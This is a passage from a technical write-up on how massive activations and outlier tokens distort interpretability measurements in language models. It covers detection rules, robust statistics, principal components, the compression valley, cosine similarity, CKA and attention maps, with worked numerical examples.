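The mean is 109 and the standard deviation is 313, so the first token is (1000 − 109) / 313 = 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. The rule misses it. Raising its norm to a million would not help, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion. For n values, the largest possible distance from the mean is

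(n − 1) / √n standard deviations

For n = 10, this limit is 9 / 3.16 = 2.85. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which raises the limit to exactly 3, but that still does not exceed the threshold. Taking logarithms first does not help, since the limit holds for any ten numbers.

The median of the same norms is 10, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that value, is 1. The outlier has almost no influence on either. Analysts usually multiply the MAD by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation in normally distributed data. The first token is then 990 / 1.48, or about 670, scaled MADs from the median, while the longest ordinary vector is only 1.3 away.

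However, the MAD can be too sensitive. If the token with norm 12 had a norm of 15 instead, it would be 3.4 scaled deviations from the median and the rule would catch it, even though 15 is only 1.5 times the median. A cutoff of 10 times the median would catch only the first token. A multiple of the median is usually the better choice for values as extreme as massive activations.

Longer texts reduce masking but do not eliminate it. A single outlier can exceed the three-deviation threshold only if the text has at least 11 tokens, and two equal outliers can do so only if it has at least 21. A very large outlier can hide a smaller one even in a longer text. In a 100-token text with one norm of 1,000, one of 100 and the rest at about 10, the token with norm 100 is only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

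Median-based rules fail once half the tokens are outliers, as in the repeated-token texts that Gu and colleagues used, because the median is then very large and no token stands out. Comparing the median with its value on ordinary text reveals the problem.

### Where the rules disagree

A fixed list of special tokens and punctuation misses ordinary words that carry massive activations. Owen and colleagues found such activations on words like "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. Fine-tuning can also create new outliers. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) found that new sinks appeared as Llama models were fine-tuned to transcribe speech, both on the markers around the audio and video input and on words of the prompt. Two of the rules agreed here, since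 activations at least 1,000 times the median occurred only on the sink tokens.

Two rules for identifying sink tokens disagree sharply in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, compared Sun and colleagues' rule with one borrowed from vision-language models. The borrowed rule uses only a fixed set of coordinates, divides each value by the root mean square of the token's entries, and labels the token a sink if a result is 20 or more. In the deeper layers, it labelled most tokens as sinks, including the image tokens that showed a helicopter when the question was whether one was visible. Sun and colleagues' rule typically found one sink per layer.

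The borrowed rule fails partly because it measures how concentrated a vector is, regardless of its length. The model's vectors have 3,584 entries, so a token passes as soon as one of the chosen coordinates holds 20² / 3,584, or 11%, of its vector's squared length. Yoo and colleagues also found that all the chosen coordinates were outlier dimensions, which are large on many tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the coordinates with massive activations are not outlier dimensions, so the same rule would be less likely to fail there.

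A rule that looks for spikes in known coordinates can also miss sinks. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for image tokens whose vectors kept translating to the same meaningless vocabulary words from layer to layer. Such a rule missed 43% of the tokens they found. In one image, two of the five tokens that persistently attracted attention had no spike in coordinates 1415 and 2533 at the layer examined. Chen and colleagues also report better accuracy for their own method, but this comparison is less convincing because their reference set consists of tokens that receive high attention, and their method itself uses attention scores.

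For vision models, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) classifies an image token as a sink if the CLS token, which summarises the whole image, attends to it at least as much as to itself. Some tokens with massive activations don't meet this threshold. Other tokens develop massive activations only after the original ones are removed, so any experiment that deletes outlier tokens from the input needs to repeat the detection step afterwards.

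In hybrid linear-attention models, the token with the largest activation changes from layer to layer more often than in a standard transformer. A plot of the maximum at each layer can therefore combine values from different tokens while appearing to track a single token. The hybrid study avoids this by choosing the token that receives the most attention from later tokens, averaged over all heads and full-attention layers, and then following that token's largest entry through every layer. Because this choice doesn't depend on activation size, the method can still show that a sink has no massive activation.

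### Signs of a wrong rule and a checklist

If a rule misses outliers, a histogram of the remaining tokens' norms still shows a second cluster at large values. PC1 may also still account for most of the variance, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B when the input has no BOS token and the analyst drops only the first position. If a rule flags too many tokens, they include many ordinary words, often more at deeper layers, and no clear gap separates their norms from those of the other tokens. A few ordinary words with norms far above the rest may be genuine outliers, as in Gemma 3.

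For a new model, the following checks cover the most common mistakes:

1. Print the first tokens of several inputs exactly as the model receives them, and look for a missing or doubled BOS token and for padding on the left.
2. Record norms at every layer in 32-bit precision, using varied text and the prompt format of the planned study.
3. Place the cutoff in the gap between the two clusters. If there is no gap, report that there is none.
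4. Halve and double the cutoff, and check that the selected tokens stay the same at each layer in the analysis.
5. Read about 50 of the selected tokens in context, and plot the norms of the tokens that remain.
6. Compare the selected tokens with those that receive the most attention, and examine every mismatch.
7. Repeat the measurement after fine-tuning, after a change to the BOS setting and for every new checkpoint.

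## Calculating how far a few tokens can move a result

Suppose a model reads a text of 128 tokens, and some measurement of its activations is 1,000 for the first token and 1 for each of the others. The mean is (127 + 1,000) / 128 = 8.8, which is typical of none of the tokens, while the median is 1. Robust statistics, the study of how estimates respond to a small share of unusual data, has formulas for calculating such effects in advance. These formulas apply to outlier tokens more readily than the field's advice does, because the field developed around measurement errors and outlier tokens may not be errors.

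### Contamination, influence and breakdown

Huber, in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002), credits a 1960 paper by Tukey with showing how sensitive some standard procedures are to seemingly negligible departures from their assumptions. Tukey mixed values from a normal distribution with a few values from one three times as wide. When the wider distribution supplies 10% of the data, even the median is more precise than the mean. Hampel notes in *Robust Estimation* (1973) that the mean is then only about 70% efficient, which means an ideal estimator would need only 70% as much data for the same precision.

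Huber turned the idea into a general contamination model in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992):

F = (1 − ε) · G + ε · H

G is the distribution of interest, H is any other distribution, and ε is the small share of data that comes from H. In the 128-token example, every value from G is 1, every value from H is 1,000, and ε is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

The influence function measures what a tiny amount of contamination at a single value x does to an estimator T. Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats it as essentially the estimator's first derivative:

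IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here δₓ is a distribution with all its weight on x. For the mean, the influence function is x − μ, where μ is the mean of F, so its size grows without limit as x moves away from μ. For the median m of a smooth distribution with density f, it is +1/(2f(m)) for any x above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for any x below. Values of 2 and 1,000 therefore have the same influence on the median if both are above it.

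Tukey's sensitivity curve is a version of the influence function for real samples. It is n times the change in an estimate caused by adding one value to n − 1 others. In the example, adding the first token raises the mean from 1 to 8.805 but leaves the median unchanged. Multiplying the change in the mean by 128 gives 999, which is exactly the distance between the first token and the mean of the others.

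An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of data points that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when they are replaced with arbitrary values. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) uses this definition, which it takes from Donoho and Huber. Replacing one point is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n. The median of 128 values withstands 63 replacements and fails at 64. No reasonable estimator can do better than about 50%, because beyond that there is no way to tell the good data from the bad.

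A higher breakdown point is not always worth having. Huber wrote in a 2002 essay that uncritically insisting on breakdown points near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using procedures with breakdown points below 5%. A breakdown point of 5% is ample when one token in 128 is an outlier, but it may be too low for short prompts, where a single outlier among ten tokens already makes up 10% of the data.

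### Estimators between the mean and the median

Several estimators limit the effect of outliers while using more of the data than the median does. The table shows their values for the ten norms from the previous section: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 1,000.

| Estimator | Treatment of the norm of 1,000 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | full weight | 109 |
| 10% trimmed mean | drops it, along with the smallest value | 10.25 |
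| 10% winsorised mean | replaces it by 12, and the smallest value by 9 | 10.3 |
| Huber's M-estimator | limits its pull | 10.25 |
| Tukey's bisquare | gives it no weight | 10 |
| Median | counts only its rank | 10 |

M-estimators cover most of this range with a single equation. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, write it as

Σ ψ((xᵢ − μ) / s) = 0

where μ is the estimate, s is a robust measure of spread such as the scaled median absolute deviation, and ψ determines how strongly each value pulls. If ψ(u) = u, the solution is the mean. If ψ(u) is only the sign of u, it is the median. Huber's choice follows the mean up to a limit c and is constant beyond it:

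ψ(u) = u · min(1, c / |u|)

With c = 1.5, a norm of 1,000 affects the estimate no more than one 1.5 scaled deviations from the centre. Huber's *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (1984) shows that M-estimators with a symmetric loss and a bounded, non-decreasing ψ have a breakdown point of 1/2. Tukey's bisquare has a ψ that returns to zero, so very distant values have no effect.

Tukey proposed winsorising to reduce the influence of extreme values without eliminating that influence, but Huber recounts that trimming later turned out to do exactly this. In the example of ten norms, if the outlier were 0 instead of 1,000, the trimmed mean would drop the 0 and the 12, and the estimate would be 9.75 instead of 10.25. The estimate still depends on which side the outlier is on, though not on its size, because the side determines which ordinary value the procedure drops at the other end.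 Outlier tokens are always on the high side of the norm distribution, so a symmetric trimmed mean slightly overestimates the ordinary norm.

The choice among these methods matters less for massive activations than for most data. Hampel describes simulations that compared these methods with simple rejection rules, which discard outliers and average the rest. The rejection rules did about as well as the best alternatives when the outliers were distant and clearly separate, but considerably worse when the data merely had somewhat heavy tails. A clear gap in the histogram of token norms is therefore also evidence that simple exclusion will lose little precision, though researchers still have to decide whether a result without those tokens answers their question.

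### One token can fix the first principal component

The mean responds in proportion to an outlier's distance. Covariances respond to the square of that distance. For a covariance matrix C, the influence function is

IF(x) = (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ − C

so a token with 100 times the usual distance from the mean counts as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens. Principal components come from the covariance matrix and inherit the problem. Robust replacements for the matrix exist, but the best known, the minimum covariance determinant, needs more data points than dimensions and works best with more than five times as many. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods above about 20 dimensions, far below the thousands of coordinates in a residual stream.

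Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove how large the effect must be. Put the tokens' vectors into a matrix with one row per token. Let M be the squared norm of the outlier token and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let σ₁² be the largest amount of total squared norm that lies along any single direction. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the outlier. It is the average of cos²θ over the other tokens, weighted by their squared norms, where θ is each token's angle to the outlier.

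The proof takes one step. Choose the direction of the outlier itself. All of M lies along it, and each other token adds its squared norm times cos²θ, which gives αR in total. The best direction must hold at least as much as this one. Dividing by the total M + R gives the corollary, with c = M / R:

share of the first direction ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1) ≥ c / (c + 1)

The last form does not depend on alignment. If 127 tokens have norm 1 and one has norm 100, M is 10,000 and R is 127. At least 10,000 / 10,127, or 98.7%, of the total squared norm then lies in one direction, wherever the other 127 vectors point. The table gives this lower bound for other cases.

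| Outlier norm relative to the others | 128 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 44.1% | 2.4% |
| 30 times | 87.6% | 18.0% |
| 100 times | 98.7% | 70.9% |
| 1,000 times | 99.99% | 99.6% |

Longer texts weaken the effect, but pooling many short texts does not, because each text has its own first token and these tokens' vectors are nearly parallel. The theorem concerns total squared norm, whereas principal component analysis first subtracts the mean, but this makes little difference in the example. If the other 127 vectors average to zero, the minimum share after centring is still 98.7%.

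### What the compression valley measures

The same calculation explains a puzzling result about the middle layers of language models. Researchers measure how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions with the matrix-based entropy:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of total squared norm along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. H is 7 bits if 128 tokens spread evenly over 128 directions, and 0 if they all lie along one direction. In many models, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end. This dip is the compression valley, which earlier work interpreted as an information bottleneck, where the model discards unneeded detail.

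Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive an upper limit on the entropy from their theorem. With p for the minimum share from the corollary and r for the number of directions,

H ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

For p = 98.7% and r = 128, the limit is about 0.18 bits out of a possible 7, so one long vector is enough to produce a deep valley.

Their measurements fit this closely. They ran 7,500 mathematics word problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and recorded the BOS token's norm, the entropy and the sink rate at every layer. The entropy fell below 0.5 bits at the layers where the norm jumped. Changes in norm and entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. The correlation with the sink rate one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. Code, prose and other mathematics problems gave similar results. In Pythia-410M, the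 calculated limits nearly matched the measured values in the middle layers, even without the alignment term. In checkpoints from Pythia's training, the jump in norm, the drop in entropy and the sinks appear together at around step 1,000.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, though only on a single problem. In GPT-OSS, they see sinks on the first token, particularly in the middle layers, and suspect that massive activations there still act as a bias. Their observation of sinks conflicts with the work on "residual sinks" discussed earlier, which found none on the model's real tokens.

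Of two possible readings of the valley, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues favour the one in which it reflects how the model represents the text. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for predicting the next token. As evidence, they cite results on 32 tasks, such as classification and search, that use a model's activations. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where it was 10% to 20% higher than in early and late layers.

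The other reading is that the valley reflects a single token. The theorem supports this reading because its limit holds regardless of the other tokens' vectors. The next table gives the entropy for two opposite arrangements of the 127 ordinary vectors. In both, every ordinary vector is at right angles to the outlier.

| Ordinary tokens | Entropy with the outlier | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
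| All at right angles to one another | 0.18 bits | 6.99 bits |
| All in the same direction | 0.10 bits | 0 bits |

The ordinary tokens in the first row are as spread out as possible, and those in the second are completely compressed. With the outlier included, both rows look like a deep valley. The measure also weights tokens by their squared norm in the residual stream, but the next block receives them after RMSNorm. Apart from the learned scale factors, RMSNorm gives all vectors equal length, so the outlier accounts for 1/128 of the total squared norm.

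The evidence better supports the second reading of the entropy curve. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3%, which also suggests that one token can create most of the apparent compression. The results on classification and search are real, but half of a model's layers lie between 25% and 75% of its depth, so a peak in that range is weak evidence for compression in particular. Removing the massive activations while the model runs also weakens the valley, but it changes the later computation as well as the measurement. The two readings imply different entropies for the ordinary tokens alone, so computing that entropy at every layer of the unmodified model would be a more direct test.

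### Finding the smallest set that reverses a conclusion

The theorem covers one kind of measurement, but a method from economics is more general. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how far an analyst can change a conclusion by dropping a small share of the data, such as 1%, and look for the smallest share whose removal reverses it.

Trying every subset is impractical. There are more than a billion ways to drop 4 of 400 data points, and at one second per analysis they would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore give every data point a weight of 1 and calculate how the result φ would respond to a small change in each weight:

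ψₙ = ∂φ / ∂wₙ

This influence score, multiplied by the number of data points, is the influence function evaluated at that point. Dropping a point lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is −ψₙ, and the predictions for several points add up. The analyst sorts the scores, drops the points that push the result furthest in the chosen direction and runs the analysis again. The rerun gives the exact effect of dropping that set, so if the conclusion reverses, the result is fragile, however rough the approximation was.

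In a study of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 changed it to +7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant and in the opposite direction.

Such fragility does not require extreme values. Broderick and colleagues show that, under the approximation, a conclusion can be reversed when

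Δ / σ ≤ T

where Δ is the change needed to reverse it, σ measures the spread of the scaled influence scores, and T depends mainly on the share of data dropped. For a share of 1%, T is 0.027 if the scores follow a normal distribution and can never exceed about 0.1. None of these quantities shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whereas standard errors do. More data can therefore make an estimate look very precise while it still depends on the same small share.

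The method works well for the mean of the 128-token example. The first token's influence score is (1,000 − 8.8) / 128 = 7.74, so the predicted mean without it is 1.06, compared with a true value of 1.

The influence score can fail badly for principal components. With one token of norm 100, as before, and 127 others of norm 1, all at right angles to one another, the first direction's share is 98.7%. The score predicts that dropping the outlier would lower this share to 97.5%, but it actually falls to 0.8%. The prediction extends a straight line from the outlier's full weight, where the share hardly changes with the weight. Even at a tenth of its weight, the outlier would account for 88.7% of the total.

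The masking problem also arises here, because several outliers can hide one another's influence. If two parallel tokens have norm 100, dropping either one leaves the share at 98.8%, and the effect appears only when both are dropped. Similarly, in Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still dominated after Delisle and Tan excluded the first position. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), which applies the method to rankings of language models, discusses the same weakness. Failing to find a set that changes the ranking does not prove that the ranking is robust, although finding one does prove that it is fragile.

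Greedy methods reduce this risk by removing the most influential point, recalculating and repeating. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) constructs artificial cases in which these methods fail, but finds no realistic case in which one variant, Greedy One-Exact, fails. The method in *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, so speed is no longer a serious obstacle.

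For outlier tokens, the best first step is to drop all the candidates flagged by the previous section's detection rules at once and rerun the analysis. This is simpler than any of these searches, though a search is still useful afterwards to find out whether the remaining result depends on some other small group of tokens.

### Where the analogy with measurement errors fails

Classical robust statistics assumes that outliers come from a different source than the data of interest. Hampel's examples include misplaced decimal points, copying errors and accidentally measuring a member of another population. He considers 5% to 10% wrong values normal for a data set. These errors are not part of what researchers want to estimate, so a method that ignores them improves the estimate.

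Massive activations are not errors of this kind. The closest parallel in classical statistics is an astronomy example from Rousseeuw and Hubert. In a cluster of 47 stars, brightness rises with temperature for most stars, but four giants pull the ordinary regression line so far that it slopes downwards. A robust regression line follows the majority. The giants are correct observations of another kind of star, so the robust line suits questions about the main group but not questions about the whole cluster. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating such points instead of simply deleting them.

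Hampel also notes that robust methods do not apply when an analyst wants the true average of widely varying incomes. The highest incomes belong in that average, so a method that reduces their influence gives the wrong answer. The same is true when a researcher wants the total squared norm of a hidden state or the range of numbers a compressed model has to store.

The contamination formula makes the difference exact. The mean over all tokens is

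(1 − ε) · mean of ordinary tokens + ε · mean of outlier tokens

In the example, the mean is 0.99 + 7.81 = 8.8. If G is symmetric and H adds errors equally in both directions, the mean and the median both estimate the centre of G, and choosing between them affects only precision. With outlier tokens, they estimate different numbers. A thousand more texts would shrink both standard errors but leave the mean at 8.8 and the median at 1.

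The overall mean also depends on how long the texts are, since each text has one outlier. The mean is 32.2 with 32 tokens per text, 8.8 with 128, and 2.0 with 1,024. Analysts choose this length, often to save memory or time, so two studies of the same model can report very different means without an error in either.

Huber reports Tukey's advice to use classical and robust methods side by side and to think hard when they differ enough to matter. For outlier tokens, the first thing to consider is what the number is meant to measure.

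### Stating the target quantity

A target quantity should be defined precisely enough that two analysts with unlimited data would agree on its value. For activations, the definition has to specify the model and layer, the kind and length of text, which tokens to include, how much weight each token gets, and the summary measure. In the running example, the correct answer depends on which target is chosen.

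| Question | Target quantity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average over the whole text? | mean of all 128 tokens | 8.8 |
| What is the value for a typical token? | median of all 128 tokens | 1 |
| What is the average for tokens without massive activations? | mean of the other 127 tokens | 1 |
| What range of values must a number format cover? | maximum over all 128 tokens | 1,000 |

The second and third questions have the same answer only because all the ordinary tokens have the same value here. If their values were skewed, the median would differ from their mean even without the outlier, so using a median to estimate that mean could replace the error from the outlier with an error from the skew.

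Whether the classical theory applies also depends on the target. If the target is the mean over ordinary tokens, the outlier tokens come from outside the population of interest, and any left in the data are contamination in Huber's sense. With 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and a detection rule that misses 1% of the outliers, the remaining data contain 127,000 ordinary tokens and 10 outliers, and their mean is 1.08 instead of 1. Trimming the highest and lowest 0.1% would bring it back to 1. If the target is the mean over all tokens, the correct answer is 8.8, and excluding the outliers and then trimming gives a result 7.8 too low.

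## Checking similarity measures, attention maps, probes and steering vectors

The effect of a few outlier tokens on an analysis depends on which tokens it includes and whether the method gives more weight to vectors with large norms. One vector with a huge norm can account for almost all of a variance. Cosine similarity ignores the norm, so the same vector has little effect on an average over thousands of token pairs. A probe that uses one word per sentence may never include an outlier token.

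### Cosine similarity

Ignoring length does not protect cosine similarity from outlier dimensions, because a coordinate that is large on every token enters every comparison. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity of random token pairs. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which each have 768 coordinates. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it.

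A large but constant coordinate would raise all similarities by about the same amount and leave their order intact. To test whether the order changed, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and correlated the new similarities with the old ones. The squared correlation was 0.03 in XLNet's last layer after removing one coordinate, and 0.23 in GPT-2's last layer after removing three. In later layers, one to five coordinates therefore largely determined which tokens were measured as similar. Similarity also depended on position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

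The remedy was standardisation (z-scoring), which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Afterwards, the similarities agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers, and the apparent loss of word meaning in later layers disappeared. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme coordinates also varied strongly between tokens.

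Zeroing these coordinates barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, which suggested that cosine similarity was measuring something the models hardly used. Zeroing has a larger effect on most current models. Macocco and colleagues set the last layer's outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
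|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards frequent words such as "the". Standardising the last layer therefore suits a study of word meaning, but gives less weight to coordinates that matter for prediction.

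Outlier tokens affect cosine similarity when an analyst averages over tokens before comparing. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the token vectors of words and short concepts in several models. In the models that read from left to right, almost any two words, including random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000 until the study excluded the first position. This was noticed during debugging, not tested in a controlled experiment, but it is expected mathematically, because if one token's vector in a short input is 1,000 times as long as the rest, the average points in almost exactly the same direction as that vector.

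Another warning sign is a model that has similarly low similarity to every other model. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how twelve models arrange emotions relative to one another. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. The paper treats this as a measurement failure, because nearly all of the model's vectors point the same way and the small remaining differences are mostly noise. Repeating such a comparison on standardised activations is a quick way to check for this problem.

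### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations for the same tokens, for example from two layers or two models. It is high if tokens that are similar in one set are also similar in the other, and usually ranges from 0 to 1. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write its linear form in terms of principal components:

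CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here uᵢ is the i-th principal component of the first set, written as a unit vector with one value per token, and λᵢ is the variance along it. vⱼ and μⱼ are the same quantities for the second set. If PC1 holds nearly all the variance in both sets, the formula reduces to (u₁ · v₁)², and CKA then depends only on whether the same tokens are extreme in both.

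The 128-token example from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose layers A and B both have a first token of norm 100, orthogonal to 127 ordinary tokens of norm 1. In layer A, the ordinary tokens are also orthogonal to one another. In layer B, they form two groups that point in opposite directions. Layer C has the same two groups, but its first token has norm 1 and belongs to one of them.

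| Layers | Ordinary tokens | CKA with the first token | CKA without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | arranged differently | 0.9999 | 0.09 |
| B and C | arranged identically | 0.02 | 1 |

One token reverses both conclusions. The layers on either side of the early block that adds massive activations resemble B and C, so a CKA heatmap can show a sharp boundary there even if ordinary tokens hardly change.

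The best experimental evidence comes from image models. Nguyen and colleagues studied a pattern in which dozens of consecutive layers have almost the same CKA profile and form a bright block in the heatmap. They removed the 10% of images with the largest values along the first principal component, and the block vanished in all three training runs of the network they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. The images with the largest values shared a background colour, for example blue in one run and white in another. The block therefore reflected a real property of the model, but only for a small share of the images.

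In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) explain CKA's sensitivity to outliers and show that an analyst can often change a CKA value considerably without much change in what the network does.

Debiased CKA corrects a bias that arises when there are many more coordinates than samples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that standard CKA then approaches 1 even for unrelated random data, while the debiased version correctly gives a value near 0. Debiasing does not remove the effect of outliers, since Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator and still found the blocks.

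Both problems may have affected another result in Cárdenas Piepereit, which compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained ones with random weights, the opposite of what one would expect. The study attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. That could plausibly explain the low value, because the study's 24 concept pairs contain at most 48 items, and if one unrelated direction dominates each model, the expected CKA for 48 items is 1/47, or about 0.02. The high value for untrained models may instead come from having few samples relative to the models' widths. An approximation from Murphy and colleagues gives a standard CKA of about 0.94 for unrelated random data with 48 samples and these widths. Debiased CKA would separate the two effects.

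Measures that compare each point's nearest neighbours seem safer, and in the same study one of them ranked the trained models above the untrained ones. But they are not always robust. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shifted 2% of the points in a data set by increasing amounts. CKA fell to nearly zero, and so did two neighbour-based measures. These two find neighbours by dot product, which favours long vectors, so a single outlier can become a neighbour of many other points. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of length. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes another alternative, which compares the curved surfaces on which the data approximately lie.

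Linear CKA is still used. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) applies it to all non-padding tokens at eleven sites in each layer. Filtering out padding does not by itself remove first tokens. The risk also differs between sites, because RMSNorm gives all token vectors a similar norm at the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks, whereas the output of the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations can be extremely large for a single token.

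### Variance and the number of dimensions

Measures of dimension count how many directions are needed to explain a given share of the variance. Extreme activations can make this number very small, as in the compression valleys discussed earlier, even if the activations of ordinary tokens vary along hundreds of directions.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models and measured how many components were needed to explain 90% to 95% of the variance in each layer's activations. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, this number declined gradually through the layers. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it dropped to very few in the middle layers and rose again near the end. The drop coincided with extreme activations. The largest activation reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

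The choice of tokens may explain part of this contrast. Li and Subramani recorded activations at words in a sentence. Llama's usual settings put a BOS token first, so no word occupies the first position. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally have no BOS token, so the first word of a sentence is the outlier token. Excluding the first word of each sentence would show how much of the collapse remains.

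A model can retain information even when its representations occupy few dimensions. Li and Subramani trained probes to recognise grammatical features such as tense and number, and for English the probes' accuracy stayed near 90% to 100% at all depths, including in the models whose dimension collapsed.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) shows how such a collapse can make the result of a later step misleading. The paper compares four scores for how similarly a model represents different languages. One, here called the mixture score, measures how strongly the languages overlap within the principal components that hold 98% of the variance. Another, the neighbour score, uses the full vectors and measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages. The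 transfer score is the accuracy on other languages after training on English examples.

| Model | Components for 98% of variance | Mean cosine of random pairs | Mixture score | Neighbour score | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
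| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

In the layers with high mixture scores, a probe could not identify the language from the retained components, but it did so with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded ones. The languages appeared to overlap because the analysis had discarded the information that distinguishes them. Across 21 models, transfer had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the neighbour score, 0.52 with the mixture score and 0.14 with CKA.

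Holmström and colleagues attribute the disagreement between scores to anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. Their table suggests two different effects are involved. OPT has a mean cosine of 0.99 but needs 3,477 components. A cosine that high means that nearly all tokens share a direction, and subtracting the mean largely removes that shared direction. But a small share of extreme tokens is enough to put 98% of the variance in two components. Researchers therefore need to calculate both the mean cosine and the number of components, with and without outlier tokens.

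Outlier tokens could also affect the CKA scores through sentence length. The study averages activations over each sentence before computing CKA, and an outlier shifts the average of a short sentence more than that of a long one. The resulting differences between sentences can be larger than those from all the ordinary words. Because translations of long sentences also tend to be long, two languages could look similar because their sentence lengths match. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and repeating the calculation without first tokens would test it.

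### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight each token receives, but the effect of that weight depends on the token's value vector. A token j with weight αⱼ and value vector vⱼ adds a vector of length αⱼ‖vⱼ‖ to the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring this length in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), with each value vector first multiplied by the head's output weights. In BERT, they found that the separator token receives much attention but contributes little, because its value vector is small. Gu and colleagues later reported the same for the first token of LLaMA3-8B.

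The next table returns to the head in the "Rain fell" example, with invented lengths for the value vectors.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 96.5% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 21% |
| Rain | 1.8% | 1 | 0.018 | 39% |
| fell | 1.8% | 1 | 0.018 | 39% |

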